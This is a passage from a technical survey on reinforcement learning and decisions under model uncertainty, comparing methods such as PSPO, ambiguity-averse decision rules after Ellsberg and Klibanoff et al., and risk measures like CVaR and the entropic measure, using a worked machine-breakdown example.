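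A small ensemble also limits accuracy, no matter how many times we run each model. Suppose we estimate the value of running the machine from five sampled values of X, with four runs for each. Model risk adds 3.45/5 to the variance of the estimate and noise adds 2.21/20, so the standard deviation is 0.89. With unlimited runs of the same five models, it would still be 0.83.

PETS matched the scores of PPO, a standard method, in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks, while PPO needed far more data. Ensembles have since become the usual substitute for a posterior in large problems, but researchers still differ on how to use them. NEUBAY uses the same model throughout each simulated run, while a method from October 2026 redraws the model at every step.

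### Weighting models by their agreement with a value estimate

That method is PSPO, short for "posterior sampling-based policy optimization", by Lin and colleagues. It learns from a fixed data set and does not subtract a penalty where its models disagree. It begins by training 100 networks on the data and choosing 10 of them, all with equal prior weight. It also trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected return Q(s, a) from each state and action. Training then repeats three steps:

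1. For each model, measure how badly the critic's estimates violate the Bellman equation in that model. The score F is the average squared violation over a batch of states and actions.
2. Give each model a weight proportional to exp(−βF), where β is 1 in the main experiments.
3. Update the critic and the policy using the weighted models. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data, and a limit restricts how far it can change in one update.

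Lin and colleagues call the weights a generalised posterior, but PSPO gives more weight to models that agree with its current estimate of the return, whereas an ordinary posterior gives more weight to models that predicted the observed transitions well. If the critic's value for a working machine is 5.26, the model with X = 0.9 satisfies the Bellman equation exactly and gets 36 times the weight of the model with X = 0.5. If the critic's value is 1.82, the model with X = 0.5 gets 1.5 times the weight of the other. Neither calculation uses an observation of a machine. The data still have an influence, because all 10 networks were trained on them, but the reweighting adds no evidence about which network is right.

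This can let the critic's arbitrary starting value determine which model gets nearly all the weight. Lin and colleagues give an example with two equally likely models, one of which leads to a permanently good state and the other to a permanently bad one. The correct average value is 0. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that starts slightly above 0 settles at about 0.94 and gives the good model 98% of the weight. A critic that starts slightly below 0 ends up giving that weight to the bad model. They prove that the whole procedure converges to a single solution if the models' disagreement and the critic's errors are small enough, but they have not shown that their neural networks meet this condition.

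The reported results are nevertheless good. On 18 data sets from D4RL, the benchmark of simulated robot tasks used earlier, PSPO averaged 91.2 points, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the best of the seven rival methods. PSPO scored highest on 13 of the 18. The paper calls the advantage over PMDB statistically significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic (t = 2.02 for 18 pairs) reaches that level only in a one-sided test. PSPO also earned more than its rivals in a simulated currency sale where the exchange rate moved randomly. Each training step took about 40% longer than with PMDB.

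Both the model weights and the penalty for leaving the data's policy improved PSPO's scores. Giving all 10 models equal weight lowered the scores by 2% to 68%, depending on the data set, and removing the penalty lowered them by 5% to 79%. PSPO therefore still relies on one form of caution, the penalty.

It is less clear that the gain comes from averaging over model uncertainty. Lin and colleagues measured how evenly the weight was spread across the 10 models, expressed as an equivalent number of equally weighted models. This number was between 3.3 and 7.5 for a one-legged hopping robot, but between 1.3 and 2.0 for the running robot HalfCheetah, where PSPO was often relying on little more than one model. The weights may help mainly by removing networks that would lead to a worse policy. PSPO also consistently predicted higher returns during training than it achieved, so its predictions were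 not honest forecasts in the sense described earlier.

Lin and colleagues' theory assumes that a new model is drawn at each step. They also acknowledge that this cannot always replace keeping the same model for the whole run.

### Computing adaptive policies

Dynamic programming is valid again for adaptive policies because the state includes the belief. However, there are too many possible histories to solve any but the simplest problems exactly.

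*Tree search* deals with this by examining only the histories that matter for the next action. The program simulates many runs from the current state and records the average return after each sequence of actions and outcomes. It tries the more promising actions more often. For each run, it can draw one model from the current belief and keep it to the end, without updating the belief along the way. Models that make a history likely produce it more often, so among runs that share a history, the models already appear in their posterior proportions. In the guessing game, for example, every simulated run that continues after a wrong guess of "shirt" has "coat" as the right label. The estimates become accurate with enough simulations, but the program has to repeat the search before every real action and can easily miss benefits that appear only after many steps.

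A *recurrent policy* moves this work to the training stage. It is a neural network with an internal memory that it updates after every observation. It is trained to maximize total return on simulated runs, each with its own model drawn from the posterior. The network doesn't have to calculate a belief, but to get a high return across many models, it has to store what past observations reveal about the current one. It can then choose actions quickly. NEUBAY works this way. Other methods, such as that of Lee and colleagues (2018), calculate the belief separately and give it to the network as an input.

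Training prepares a recurrent policy only for the models in the training ensemble. If none of them resembles the true environment, the network may misinterpret its observations and adapt in the wrong direction. Training may also stop at a local optimum in which the policy never explores, because briefly trying an unfamiliar action lowers the return until the network has learned to use the result.

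## Is there reason to weigh model risk more heavily than noise?

J does not penalise spread of any kind. An owner who maximises it values the untested machine at 2.56, the same as a machine whose X is known to be 0.677. Many people would prefer the machine with the known X. They may dislike uncertain returns in general, or particularly dislike not knowing X. Ni and colleagues call averaging over the posterior "ambiguity-neutrality". The term comes from economics, where *ambiguity* means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether ambiguity aversion can be rational.

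### Why expected utility makes no distinction

A policy's return is a lottery over lotteries. The posterior draws a model, and the model then draws a run. Multiplying the probabilities turns this into a single lottery over runs:

Σ_M p(M | D) Σ_run P_M(run) G(run) = Σ_run [ Σ_M p(M | D) P_M(run) ] G(run)

This step is called the *reduction of compound lotteries*. Under the uniform belief, the machine lasts exactly t periods with probability 1/(t(t + 1)), which is 1/2 for one period, 1/6 for two and 1/12 for three. A casino could build a wheel that pays 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on with these probabilities. The wheel involves no unknown X, yet it offers the same chances of the same returns. Someone who accepts the reduction must value the two equally. (The reduction applies to whole runs. Averaging one step at a time would give the mean model instead.)

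Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, considered using probabilities of probabilities to express how unsure a person is of an opinion. He rejected the idea, crediting Max Woodbury with the argument that averaging the possible probabilities of an event gives a single "composite" probability, which would then guide decisions just as the original one did. Second-order probabilities would also lead to third-order ones, and so on without end. But Savage admitted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that neither his theory nor any other device he knew made this difference precise.

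Expected utility allows ordinary risk aversion. The decision maker applies a utility function u to the return and maximises the average of u. With logarithmic utility, the owner would swap the machine for the same sure amount as the wheel, 1.86, because u depends only on the return, not on the source of the uncertainty. Aversion to model risk alone requires a different calculation, which applies a function to each model's expected return.

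| Attitude | Untested machine | Wheel with the same chances |
|---|---|---|
| No aversion to risk | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Logarithm of the return | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Logarithm of each model's expected return | 2.10 | 2.56 |

The two kinds of aversion also respond differently to data. If endless trials established that X is 0.5, an owner with logarithmic utility for the return would still value the machine at only 1.58, because the noise remains. An owner who dislikes only model risk would value it at the full 1.82.

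### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two experiments in which many people make choices that no set of probabilities can explain. In one, urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and urn II contains exactly 50 of each. Correctly betting on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but most prefer urn II whether the bet is on red or on black. If probabilities explained both preferences, red and black would each have a probability below one-half in urn I, which is impossible.

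The other experiment uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III. This violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires people to ignore any outcome in which both options pay the same. Bets I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Without the yellow column, III is identical to I and IV to II, so anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

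Ellsberg's evidence was informal, though he cites an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that supported it. He gave most weight to what people did after someone pointed out that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some corrected their choices, but a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept them. Ellsberg concluded that people judge how good their information is as well as how likely the outcomes are. He used "ambiguity" to describe this quality of information, and considered it high when information is scarce, unreliable or contradictory. Seeing a small sample from urn I, such as two red balls and two black, only slightly reduced people's reluctance to bet on it.

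These choices show that many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, even after reflection, but not whether they are right to do so.

### A second utility function for models

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that allows Ellsberg's pattern while keeping a probability for each model. In the notation used here, a policy π scores

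Σ p(M | D) × φ( E[ u(G) | π, M ] )

The function u describes the attitude to ordinary risk within a model, and the increasing function φ describes the attitude to model risk. If φ is linear, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave (flattening as values rise), a loss in one model lowers the score by more than an equal gain in an equally likely model raises it.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions. First, a person's choices among lotteries with known odds follow expected utility and reveal u. Second, their bets on which model is true also follow expected utility, and reveal their belief over models and a second utility function, v. Third, they value any option as if each model paid the sure amount they consider equivalent to the option's lottery in that model. The function φ converts u into v, and it is concave if the person is more averse to risk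 about which model is true than to risk in a lottery with known odds. Such a person might believe there is a 20% chance that an expert is right, but trust that figure less than a 20% chance in a lottery and act more cautiously on it.

Suppose u is linear, φ is the square root, and every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely. Then bet I is worth $33 and bet II about $29, and bet III about $65 and bet IV $67. These values reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, even though red and black have the same average probability.

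For the machine, we apply φ to the value of running it at each X, average the resulting scores, and find the sure value whose score equals that average. With φ(v) = −1/v, the score at each X is −(1 − 0.9X). The average score is −0.55, which is also the score of a sure value of 1.82.

| φ(v) | Value of running | Response to the offer of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v | 2.56 | Refuse |
| log v | 2.10 | Refuse |
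| −1/v | 1.82 | Accept |
| −1/v¹⁰ | 1.26 | Accept |

As φ becomes more sharply curved, the value approaches 1, the worst case. The choice of φ matters less with more data. For example, after 98 trials with 49 survivals, φ(v) = −1/v gives 1.82, only 0.01 below the posterior average.

The function −1/v gives the same value as the mean model because 1/V happens to be linear in X. Using the mean model is not always cautious, since it underestimated the cost in the leak example. The logarithm and −1/v require positive values, so neither can be applied to the leak. Klibanoff and colleagues single out φ(v) = −e^(−αv)/α, which works for both gains and losses and stays equally cautious when every value rises by the same amount. With α = 1, it gives the machine a value of 1.80.

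### Where does model risk begin?

Because φ applies only to differences between models, the result depends on what the decision maker counts as a model. In the earlier example, a factory makes equal numbers of sound and faulty machines. If the owner of a machine treats its kind as an unknown fact, there are two models, worth 10 and 1, and a logarithmic φ gives the machine a value of 3.16. If the owner instead treats its kind as the outcome of a random draw, there is one model with an expected return of 5.50, and φ makes no difference. Expected utility gives the same answer in both cases.

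Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, partly remedy this. They derive the smooth rule without starting from preferences over bets on the true model. They also study the case where the decision maker believes data could reveal the true probabilities. Model risk is then the risk that such data would remove. But the owner must still decide which data to imagine. Unlimited factory records would show only that half the machines are sound, while repeated trials of this machine would show whether it is one of them.

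Larry Epstein (2010) used further thought experiments to question whether the smooth rule separates a person's beliefs from their attitude to ambiguity. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that the rule handles these experiments without difficulty. Even if the reply is right, the owner still has to choose between 3.16 and 5.50.

### Changed plans and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because they involve a single decision. Their objection applies to both the smooth rule and the worst-case rule, and Ellsberg's second urn is enough to show this.

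Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball is yellow, and its holder can add either red or black as a second winning color, which gives bets III and IV. With the square-root φ, these are worth $65 and $67, so the holder plans to add black. The holder then learns that the ball is not yellow. After a Bayesian update, red and black each have an average probability of one-half, but the bet on red is now worth about $49 and the bet on black about $48, so the holder switches to red. The worst-case rule leads to the same switch, with larger differences. Under that rule, adding red is worth $33 and adding black $67 before the holder learns that the ball is not yellow, and afterward red is still worth $33 but black is worth nothing.

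A holder who does not foresee the switch might pay a small fee for a ticket that lets them add black later, then add red instead. This leaves them strictly worse off than if they had taken the ticket covering red and yellow, which was available without the fee. A holder who foresees the switch would pay up to $1.50 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow, so that they can choose black without knowing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find it absurd to pay to avoid relevant evidence.

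The holder could instead stick to the original plan, but then the choice depends on money already spent. Suppose the ticket covers yellow only if the holder pays extra. Under the worst-case rule, a holder who can add yellow for $30 will do so and plan to bet on black, while one who would have to pay $40 will decline and plan to bet on red. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, both have the same information, and their remaining options differ only by a fee that neither can change, yet they still bet on different colours. Hanany and Klibanoff proposed updating rules that justify such behaviour by discarding some models after the fee is paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They suggest that people distrust unknown odds because in ordinary life an opponent may have rigged them, and carry this habit into experiments where it doesn't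 apply.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that a theory can fully achieve only two of three goals: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, letting later choices depend only on what can still happen, and guaranteeing that people carry out their plans. Expected utility achieves the last two by excluding aversion to ambiguity. Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to end up with a strictly worse result, but defends ambiguity-averse people who refuse information, because they are trading the benefit of information against the benefit of being bound to a plan. If they could commit in advance to what they would do after each piece of news, free information could never hurt them, because the plan could ignore it.

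This defence is stronger for policies than for people. A computer that executes a fixed policy will not depart from it halfway through a run, and the policy can still be adaptive. In the slot-machine problem, for example, always pulling the familiar arm earns 50 on average. The policy with ten trial pulls is worth about 56 even to a cautious decision maker who applies −1/v to each model's expected total, so this decision maker would choose to experiment. The objection applies again if the program replans at every step, because it may then abandon the plan that justified its earlier actions.

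### Is caution a preference or an admission of ignorance?

If the prior matches how often each kind of machine occurs, owners who use −1/v and sell for 2 give up an average of 0.56 per machine. They are entitled to that preference, but selling does not correct any error in their forecasts.

Most priors have much weaker support than this. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) describes a health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents some deaths and may cause others, and nobody knows either probability. The official could pick two numbers and maximise expected utility without breaking any of Savage's axioms, but the decision would rest on invented numbers and be hard to defend to a bereaved parent. Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs must be consistent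 with each other and supported by evidence, and that sometimes no choice fully meets both demands. A default option or a cautious rule may then be more reasonable than a precise but arbitrary prior.

Gilboa and colleagues also question how far the axioms apply to choices between large courses of action. To use the axioms, the decision maker must imagine a complete state of the world that specifies how every option would turn out. When a patient is treated under one policy, no one can observe what would have happened under another. They find the sure-thing principle less compelling when it relies on such constructed states than when it relies on an observable event such as drawing a yellow ball.

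*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) offers a way to distinguish choices settled by the evidence from choices that also depend on caution. Its "objective" ranking puts one option above another only if it is at least as good under every plausible probability distribution. Its "subjective" ranking compares the options' worst cases, so it can rank any two options. If we treat each value of X as one of these distributions, the objective ranking favors refusing an offer of 0.90 for the machine, because running it is worth at least 1 for every X. Accepting an offer of 2 is better for some values of X and worse for others, so the objective ranking puts neither option above the other. The subjective ranking favors selling because it compares worst cases, not because there is evidence that X is low.

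A single decision cannot show whether caution comes from aversion to model risk or from a pessimistic belief. An owner who adds one imaginary breakdown to the uniform belief, and has no aversion to model risk, values the machine at 1.65 and also accepts the offer of 2. Bets on both survival and breakdown can distinguish the two explanations, as Ellsberg's bets on opposite outcomes did. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the machine survives its first period, and another pays 1 if it breaks down. The pessimistic owner values them at 0.33 and 0.67. An owner with a uniform belief and a logarithmic φ values each at 0.37, even though the two together are certain to pay 1.

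Practical methods may also need caution because a policy optimised on a small ensemble can overfit it, so its average return over the ensemble tends to be too high. A penalty can offset this bias even if the decision maker is not averse to model risk. In that case, the penalty corrects for a poor approximation to the posterior, so it should shrink as the approximation improves. Its size should depend on measured errors rather than on the decision maker's aversion to ambiguity.

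A decision maker may also distrust the posterior because of possibilities it leaves out. A concave φ does not protect against these, because it responds only to differences between the models the posterior includes. Suppose the owner of a used machine takes X to be 0.5, based on thousands of tests of new machines. The posterior then contains almost no model risk, so every φ in the table gives a value of about 1.82. If wear has reduced the machine's X to 0.2, running it is worth only 1.22, but even an owner with the most cautious φ will turn down an offer of 1.50.

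## How is extra caution about model risk built into the objective, and what does it cost?

The smooth rule adds caution by applying a concave function to each model's expected return before averaging over models. Most algorithms instead leave the expected returns unchanged and replace the average with an *outer risk measure*, which gives more weight to models with low expected returns or ignores those with high ones. These algorithms differ in which measure they use, where in the calculation they apply it, and whether it also covers process noise.

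### Four measures for the machine

Suppose we list a policy's expected returns under all plausible models, from worst to best. The *quantile* at 10% is the value that separates the worst tenth of the models, by posterior probability, from the rest. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average over that worst tenth. The *worst case* is the lowest value that any plausible model gives. The *entropic risk measure* uses all the models but gives the bad ones more weight:

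−(1/a) × ln( Σ p(M | D) × e^(−aV(M)) )

V(M) is the policy's expected return in model M, and increasing *a* means more caution. This objective is the smooth rule with the exponential φ, converted back into an equivalent guaranteed return.

Under the uniform belief, the worst tenth of the models are those with X below 0.1. The machine is worth 1.10 at X = 0.1 and 1.05 on average across the models below it. The table shows how the measures change with data.

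| | No data | 4 of 8 trials survived | 49 of 98 trials survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.56 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| Entropic, a = 1 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 10% quantile | 1.10 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The worst case never changes, because no finite number of survivals rules out an X close to 0. The other measures approach the average as the posterior narrows.

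A quantile does not depend on how bad the models below it are or how good the models above it are. If a policy is disastrous in 9% of the models, the 10% quantile does not reflect it. An owner who goes by the median values the untested machine at 1.82 and sells it for 2, even though it is worth up to 10 under some of the better models. CVaR depends on the size of the losses in the tail, but not on anything above the tail. An owner who goes by CVaR would run the machine rather than accept an offer of 2 only if the tail included at least 89% of the models.

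### Applying the measure once, across models

The simplest cautious objective changes only the outer level of J. It chooses the policy π that maximises

ρ_M( E[ G | π, M ] )

G is the return of a run, and ρ_M is a risk measure over the posterior on models. When ρ_M is a quantile, the objective becomes the *percentile criterion*, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010. The decision maker looks for the policy with the highest guarantee y, where the policy's expected return is at least y with a posterior probability of, say, 90%.

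This objective protects against committing to a policy that does poorly run after run because the environment differs from what the data suggested. It does not protect against bad luck. For example, a machine known to have X = 0.5 is worth 1.82 under all these measures, although half of such machines break down after one period.

This kind of caution can also stop a policy from learning. In the slot-machine problem, ten trial pulls of the unseen arm raised the expected total from 50 to 60.2. But in half of the models the unseen arm is worse, so the trial loses a little, and the trial policy earns only 46.9 on average across those models. A decision maker who uses CVaR will therefore reject the trial unless the tail includes about 70% of the models. One who uses the smooth rule with −1/v, which also counts the large gains in the other models, will accept it.

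No Bellman equation is available for most objectives of this form, but a program can still follow the gradient. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) do this in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* for any *coherent* risk measure, a class that includes CVaR but not the quantile. Their method uses the known result that a coherent measure equals the average under the worst permitted reweighting of the posterior. The program finds that reweighting for the current policy, calculates the gradient in each sampled model, and averages the gradients with the new weights. When the measure is CVaR over the worst tenth of models, each model in that tenth gets ten times its usual weight and the rest get none.

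Their method also allows any loss that is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, not just a total cost. They prove that after T steps with r sampled models each, the remaining error is of order 1/√T + 1/√r. This guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero, which can also happen at a local optimum. Sampling is also less efficient than for J. Of 100 sampled models, only about ten affect a step that targets the worst tenth, and only about one affects a step that targets the worst hundredth.

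### Applying the measure at every step

A plan that is best under a measure applied once may stop being best partway through the run, as happened to the ticket holder who switched colours. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by building the measure into the Bellman equation for the belief state:

V(s, b) = max_a ρ_{M~b}( E[ r + γV(s′, b′) | s, a, M ] )

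At each step, the decision maker calculates the expected result in every model, applies ρ to the current belief b, and continues with the updated belief b′. The values of later states already include this caution, so the initial plan remains optimal. If ρ is the average, the equation becomes that of the Bayes-adaptive process.

This protects against model risk at each decision, given the information available by then. The resulting score is harder to interpret, as the machine example shows. In the table, "worst half" means CVaR over the worst 50% of the models.

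| Where the measure applies | Worst tenth | Worst half | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, across fixed models | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2.56 |
| Every step, with belief updates | 1.06 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| Every step, without belief updates | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.82 |

When the measure is applied once, the worst half is always the models with X below 0.5. When it is applied at every step, the average X in the worst half is 0.25 in the first period. If the machine survives, the belief shifts towards higher values of X, and the average in the new worst half rises to 0.47, then to 0.60 after a second survival. The stepwise score is therefore less cautious here than the score from applying the measure once. Lin, Ren and Zhou derive an inequality implying that the stepwise score is never the less cautious of the two. But the last step of their derivation averages later costs over the updated belief instead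 of keeping one model throughout, and the machine is a counterexample to the inequality when models are fixed.

Lin, Ren and Zhou tested the method on a gambler who plays six rounds and can bet up to 5 in each. A win pays twice the bet and a loss costs the bet, so betting is worthwhile if the probability of winning is above 1/3. The gambler does not know this probability but has a record of ten past results. They generated 100 such records for each of two true probabilities and calculated how much each policy would earn under the true probability.

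| Policy | Mean profit at 0.45 | Variance | Mean profit at 0.55 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 6.30 | 26.46 | 17.95 | 34.22 |
| Worst 60% of models, every step | 8.82 | 9.92 | 17.83 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, every step | 2.38 | 7.02 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Worst case, applied once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The moderately cautious policy earned more than the best-estimate policy in one case and almost the same in the other. Its earnings also depended much less on which ten results the gambler happened to have. In one instance, applying the worst case led the gambler never to bet.

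Caution may explain only part of the moderately cautious policy's advantage. At a true probability of 0.45, the best-estimate policy placed no bets in 40 of the 100 data sets because the records showed too few wins. The moderately cautious policy also placed no bets at first in those cases, but it started betting later in response to new results, whereas the best-estimate policy never updated its estimate. An adaptive policy that maximises the plain average would separate the effect of caution from that of learning, but the reported averages do not include one. The sample was also unlucky for the best-estimate policy. With ten results per data set, too few wins should appear in about 27 data sets out of 100, which would put its average profit at 7.7.

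The positive profits under the stepwise worst case are also puzzling. If the prior allows every winning probability, no run of wins can rule out a low one, so a policy based on the exact worst case would never start betting. The profits probably arise because the program represented beliefs on a finite grid.

With 100 past results instead of ten, the best-estimate policy was slightly ahead, with 9.45 against 9.26 at a true probability of 0.45 and 18.25 against 18.12 at 0.55. In a second test, which used ten past records of demand to decide how to stock a warehouse, the moderately cautious policy had an average cost of 81.6, compared with 84.4 for the best estimate and 99.8 for the worst case applied once. But the moderately cautious policy took 49 minutes to compute, while the best-estimate policy took under three seconds. An approximation reduced the 49 minutes to under four but raised the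 average cost to 83.6.

### How quickly the caution fades

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) simplifies the stepwise rule for an agent that learns over many episodes. The agent updates its belief only after each episode, so within an episode the state no longer has to include the belief and ordinary value iteration works. The objective then treats the model as redrawn at every step, as in the last row of the machine table.

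Their main theorem gives the size of the pessimism when there are many data. At each step, the rule lowers the expected value of the next state by about

k × (posterior standard deviation of that expected value)

The factor k depends only on the share of models in the tail. It is 0.80 for the worst half, 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.67 for the worst hundredth. Solving the Bellman equation discounts these reductions and adds them up over the run. Since the posterior standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, halving the pessimism takes four times as much data. The gap between the posterior average and the mean model shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/N. A cautious policy can therefore still differ from the best-estimate policy when there is enough data that averaging over the posterior makes no noticeable difference.

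Wang and Zhou tested the rule on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with four holes. The player does not know how likely they are to slip or how hard it is to climb out of a hole. Wang and Zhou compared the rule with Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior before each episode and follows the best policy for it. The rule lost less reward during learning than Thompson sampling did, whether it averaged over the worst half, fifth or tenth of the models.

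The best amount of caution depended on how harmful it was to fall into a hole. When each attempt to climb out succeeded with probability 0.1, the best choice of tail was the worst hundredth. At 0.2 it was the worst tenth, and at 0.6 and 0.8 it was the worst fifth. In the safer versions, falling into a hole did little harm and taught the player something useful. The most cautious policies gave up that information, so they did well early on, when the player knew little, but lost more in the long run.

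The experiment also changed the number of sampled models with the tail, from one for Thompson sampling to 100 for the worst hundredth. A policy based on more samples varies less at random and therefore explores less, so the experiment does not separate the effect of caution from that of less exploration. Computing time rose from 10 to 253 seconds.

### Covering noise and model risk together

A passenger who arrives an hour late does not care whether the cause was an unusually congested city or a series of red lights. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use a taxi service of this kind to motivate a third design, which applies CVaR to the total return:

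CVaR( G )

G varies with both the model drawn and chance within the run, so the objective protects against bad results from either source. It is a form of ordinary risk aversion and does not single out model risk. Half of the untested machines break down after earning 1, so the average over the worst half of runs is 1.00. More data would not necessarily raise this average. If endless trials established that X is 0.5, the worst half of runs would still average 1.00, whereas the measure applied across models would give 1.82.

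Rigter and colleagues show how the objective divides caution between model uncertainty and process noise. They imagine an adversary who can change probabilities before the run to make the average return as low as possible. The adversary can make bad models more likely, and bad transitions more likely within each model. When the CVaR is taken over the worst fifth of returns, these changes together can make any combination of model and run at most five times as likely. For example, the adversary might double the probability of a model and make a bad run in that model 2.5 times as likely. The average return under the most harmful permitted change equals the CVaR.

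Rigter and colleagues turn the same idea into an algorithm. They add the adversary's remaining budget and the history of the run to the state, and treat the problem as a game between the policy and the adversary. They use tree search to look for good moves for both. The search needs the posterior at every branch to determine which changes the adversary may make, so it cannot just draw one model per simulated run, as it can for the plain average.

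They tested the method on a betting game and a simulated car journey, drawing a new model from the prior in each of 2,000 runs. The gambler starts with 10 and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The car's score is 80 minus its travel time.

| Problem and objective | Average | Worst fifth | Worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, average | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Betting, worst fifth | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0 |
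| Betting, worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Car, average | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Car, worst fifth | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| Car, worst 3% | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

In the betting game, the risk-averse search raised the return in the worst fifth of outcomes by 3 but lowered the average return by 12.6, and the gain is only about twice its standard error. The policy optimized for the worst 3% of outcomes hardly ever bet. The trade-off was better for the car, where the return rose by 6.3 in the worst fifth and fell by 11.8 on average. The search took about six times as long as its risk-neutral version in the betting game and three times as long for the car.

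The betting game also shows how badly the mean model can understate tail risk. Rigter and colleagues used a prior with an average winning probability of 10/11. The probability of six losses in a row is about one in 1.8 million in the mean model but 1.9% under the prior, because a few of the plausible games are almost impossible to win. A policy that minimised tail risk in the mean model therefore lost everything in the worst 3% of runs.

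### Separate weights for noise and model risk

Depeweg and colleagues let the decision maker set the price of each kind of risk. Their criterion starts from the expected total cost and adds a penalty for every period t:

E[C] + Σ_t √( w_M² × Var_M(E[c_t | M]) + w_N² × E_M(Var[c_t | M]) )

The two variances are the model-risk and noise parts of the variance split, applied to the single-period cost c_t. The weight w_M sets the penalty on model risk, and w_N sets the penalty on noise. If both weights are zero, the criterion is the ordinary posterior average. If the weights are equal, it penalises the total variance. A program estimates the two variances by simulating several runs in each of several sampled models.

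The model-risk term also measures how wrong a forecast is likely to be. If the true model is a draw from the posterior, the variance of the expected cost across models equals the average squared gap between the forecast and the true expected cost. Penalising this variance steers the policy towards situations where the forecasts are reliable.

In one experiment, Depeweg and colleagues used data from a simulator of industrial machinery, collected under a policy that varied little, so large parts of the system remained unexplored. A policy trained without any penalty had high costs when run on the simulator, and the model's cost forecasts became increasingly wrong after about 20 steps. Penalizing only model uncertainty (w_M = 4, w_N = 0) lowered the costs and brought the forecasts close to them. Raising w_M further made the forecasts more accurate, but costs rose again. Any penalty on noise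 worsened the trade-off between cost and forecast error.

In a second experiment, with a wind-turbine simulator, a noise weight of 7.5 gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that noisy conditions are those in which turbulence strongly affects the turbine's cost. No single setting suited both systems, which supports having separate weights. But the comparison relied on the true simulators, so a decision maker with only a fixed data set could not find the best weights this way.

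A penalty on spread can also lead to a bad choice. Subtracting one standard deviation of model risk from the machine's average value gives 2.56 − 1.86 = 0.70. An owner who goes by this score accepts an offer of 0.90, although running the machine is worth at least 1 for every X. The very good models count against the machine because they add to the spread. An owner who uses a quantile, CVaR or the entropic measure never makes this mistake.

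Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, give each kind of uncertainty its own risk measure instead of a weight. At every step, their rule evaluates

ρ_out( ρ_in( cost now + γ × future score ) )

The inner risk measure covers the noise within one model, and the outer one covers the differences between models under the current belief. Several earlier objectives are special cases. The rule gives the Bayes-adaptive process if both measures are averages, and the stepwise method of Lin, Ren and Zhou if only the inner one is. If the inner measure is an average and the outer one takes the worst case, the rule becomes a form of worst-case planning.

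Ma and colleagues prove that the score approaches the true model's score as the posterior narrows, under conditions on the measures and the data. The outer measure then stops adding caution, but the inner measure still does. For a machine known to have X = 0.5, an inner measure that averages the worst half of outcomes still gives a value of 1.00. In a test on financial spread betting, the composite rule's results varied less than those of policies that ignored model risk or assumed the worst case, especially with few past records. The composite rule is more flexible, but the decision maker has to justify two measures instead of one.

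### Why dynamic programming excludes most of these measures

Benyamine and colleagues proved that we can almost never apply a risk measure across the models and still use a Bellman equation on the physical states alone. Such an equation would make a cautious policy much easier to compute. Their theorem covers risk measures that are monotone and law-invariant, such as quantiles, CVaR and the entropic measure. A measure is *monotone* if a policy that is at least as good as another in every model never gets a lower score. It is *law-invariant* if the score depends only on the distribution of values, not on which model produces which value.

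| | Measures that satisfy the Bellman equation |
|---|---|
| Fixed model | Worst case, best case |
| Model redrawn at every step | Worst case, best case, average |

The equation has to hold for every problem in a broad class in which the unknown probabilities of different states are independent. The theorem therefore does not rule out that another measure works in a particular problem.

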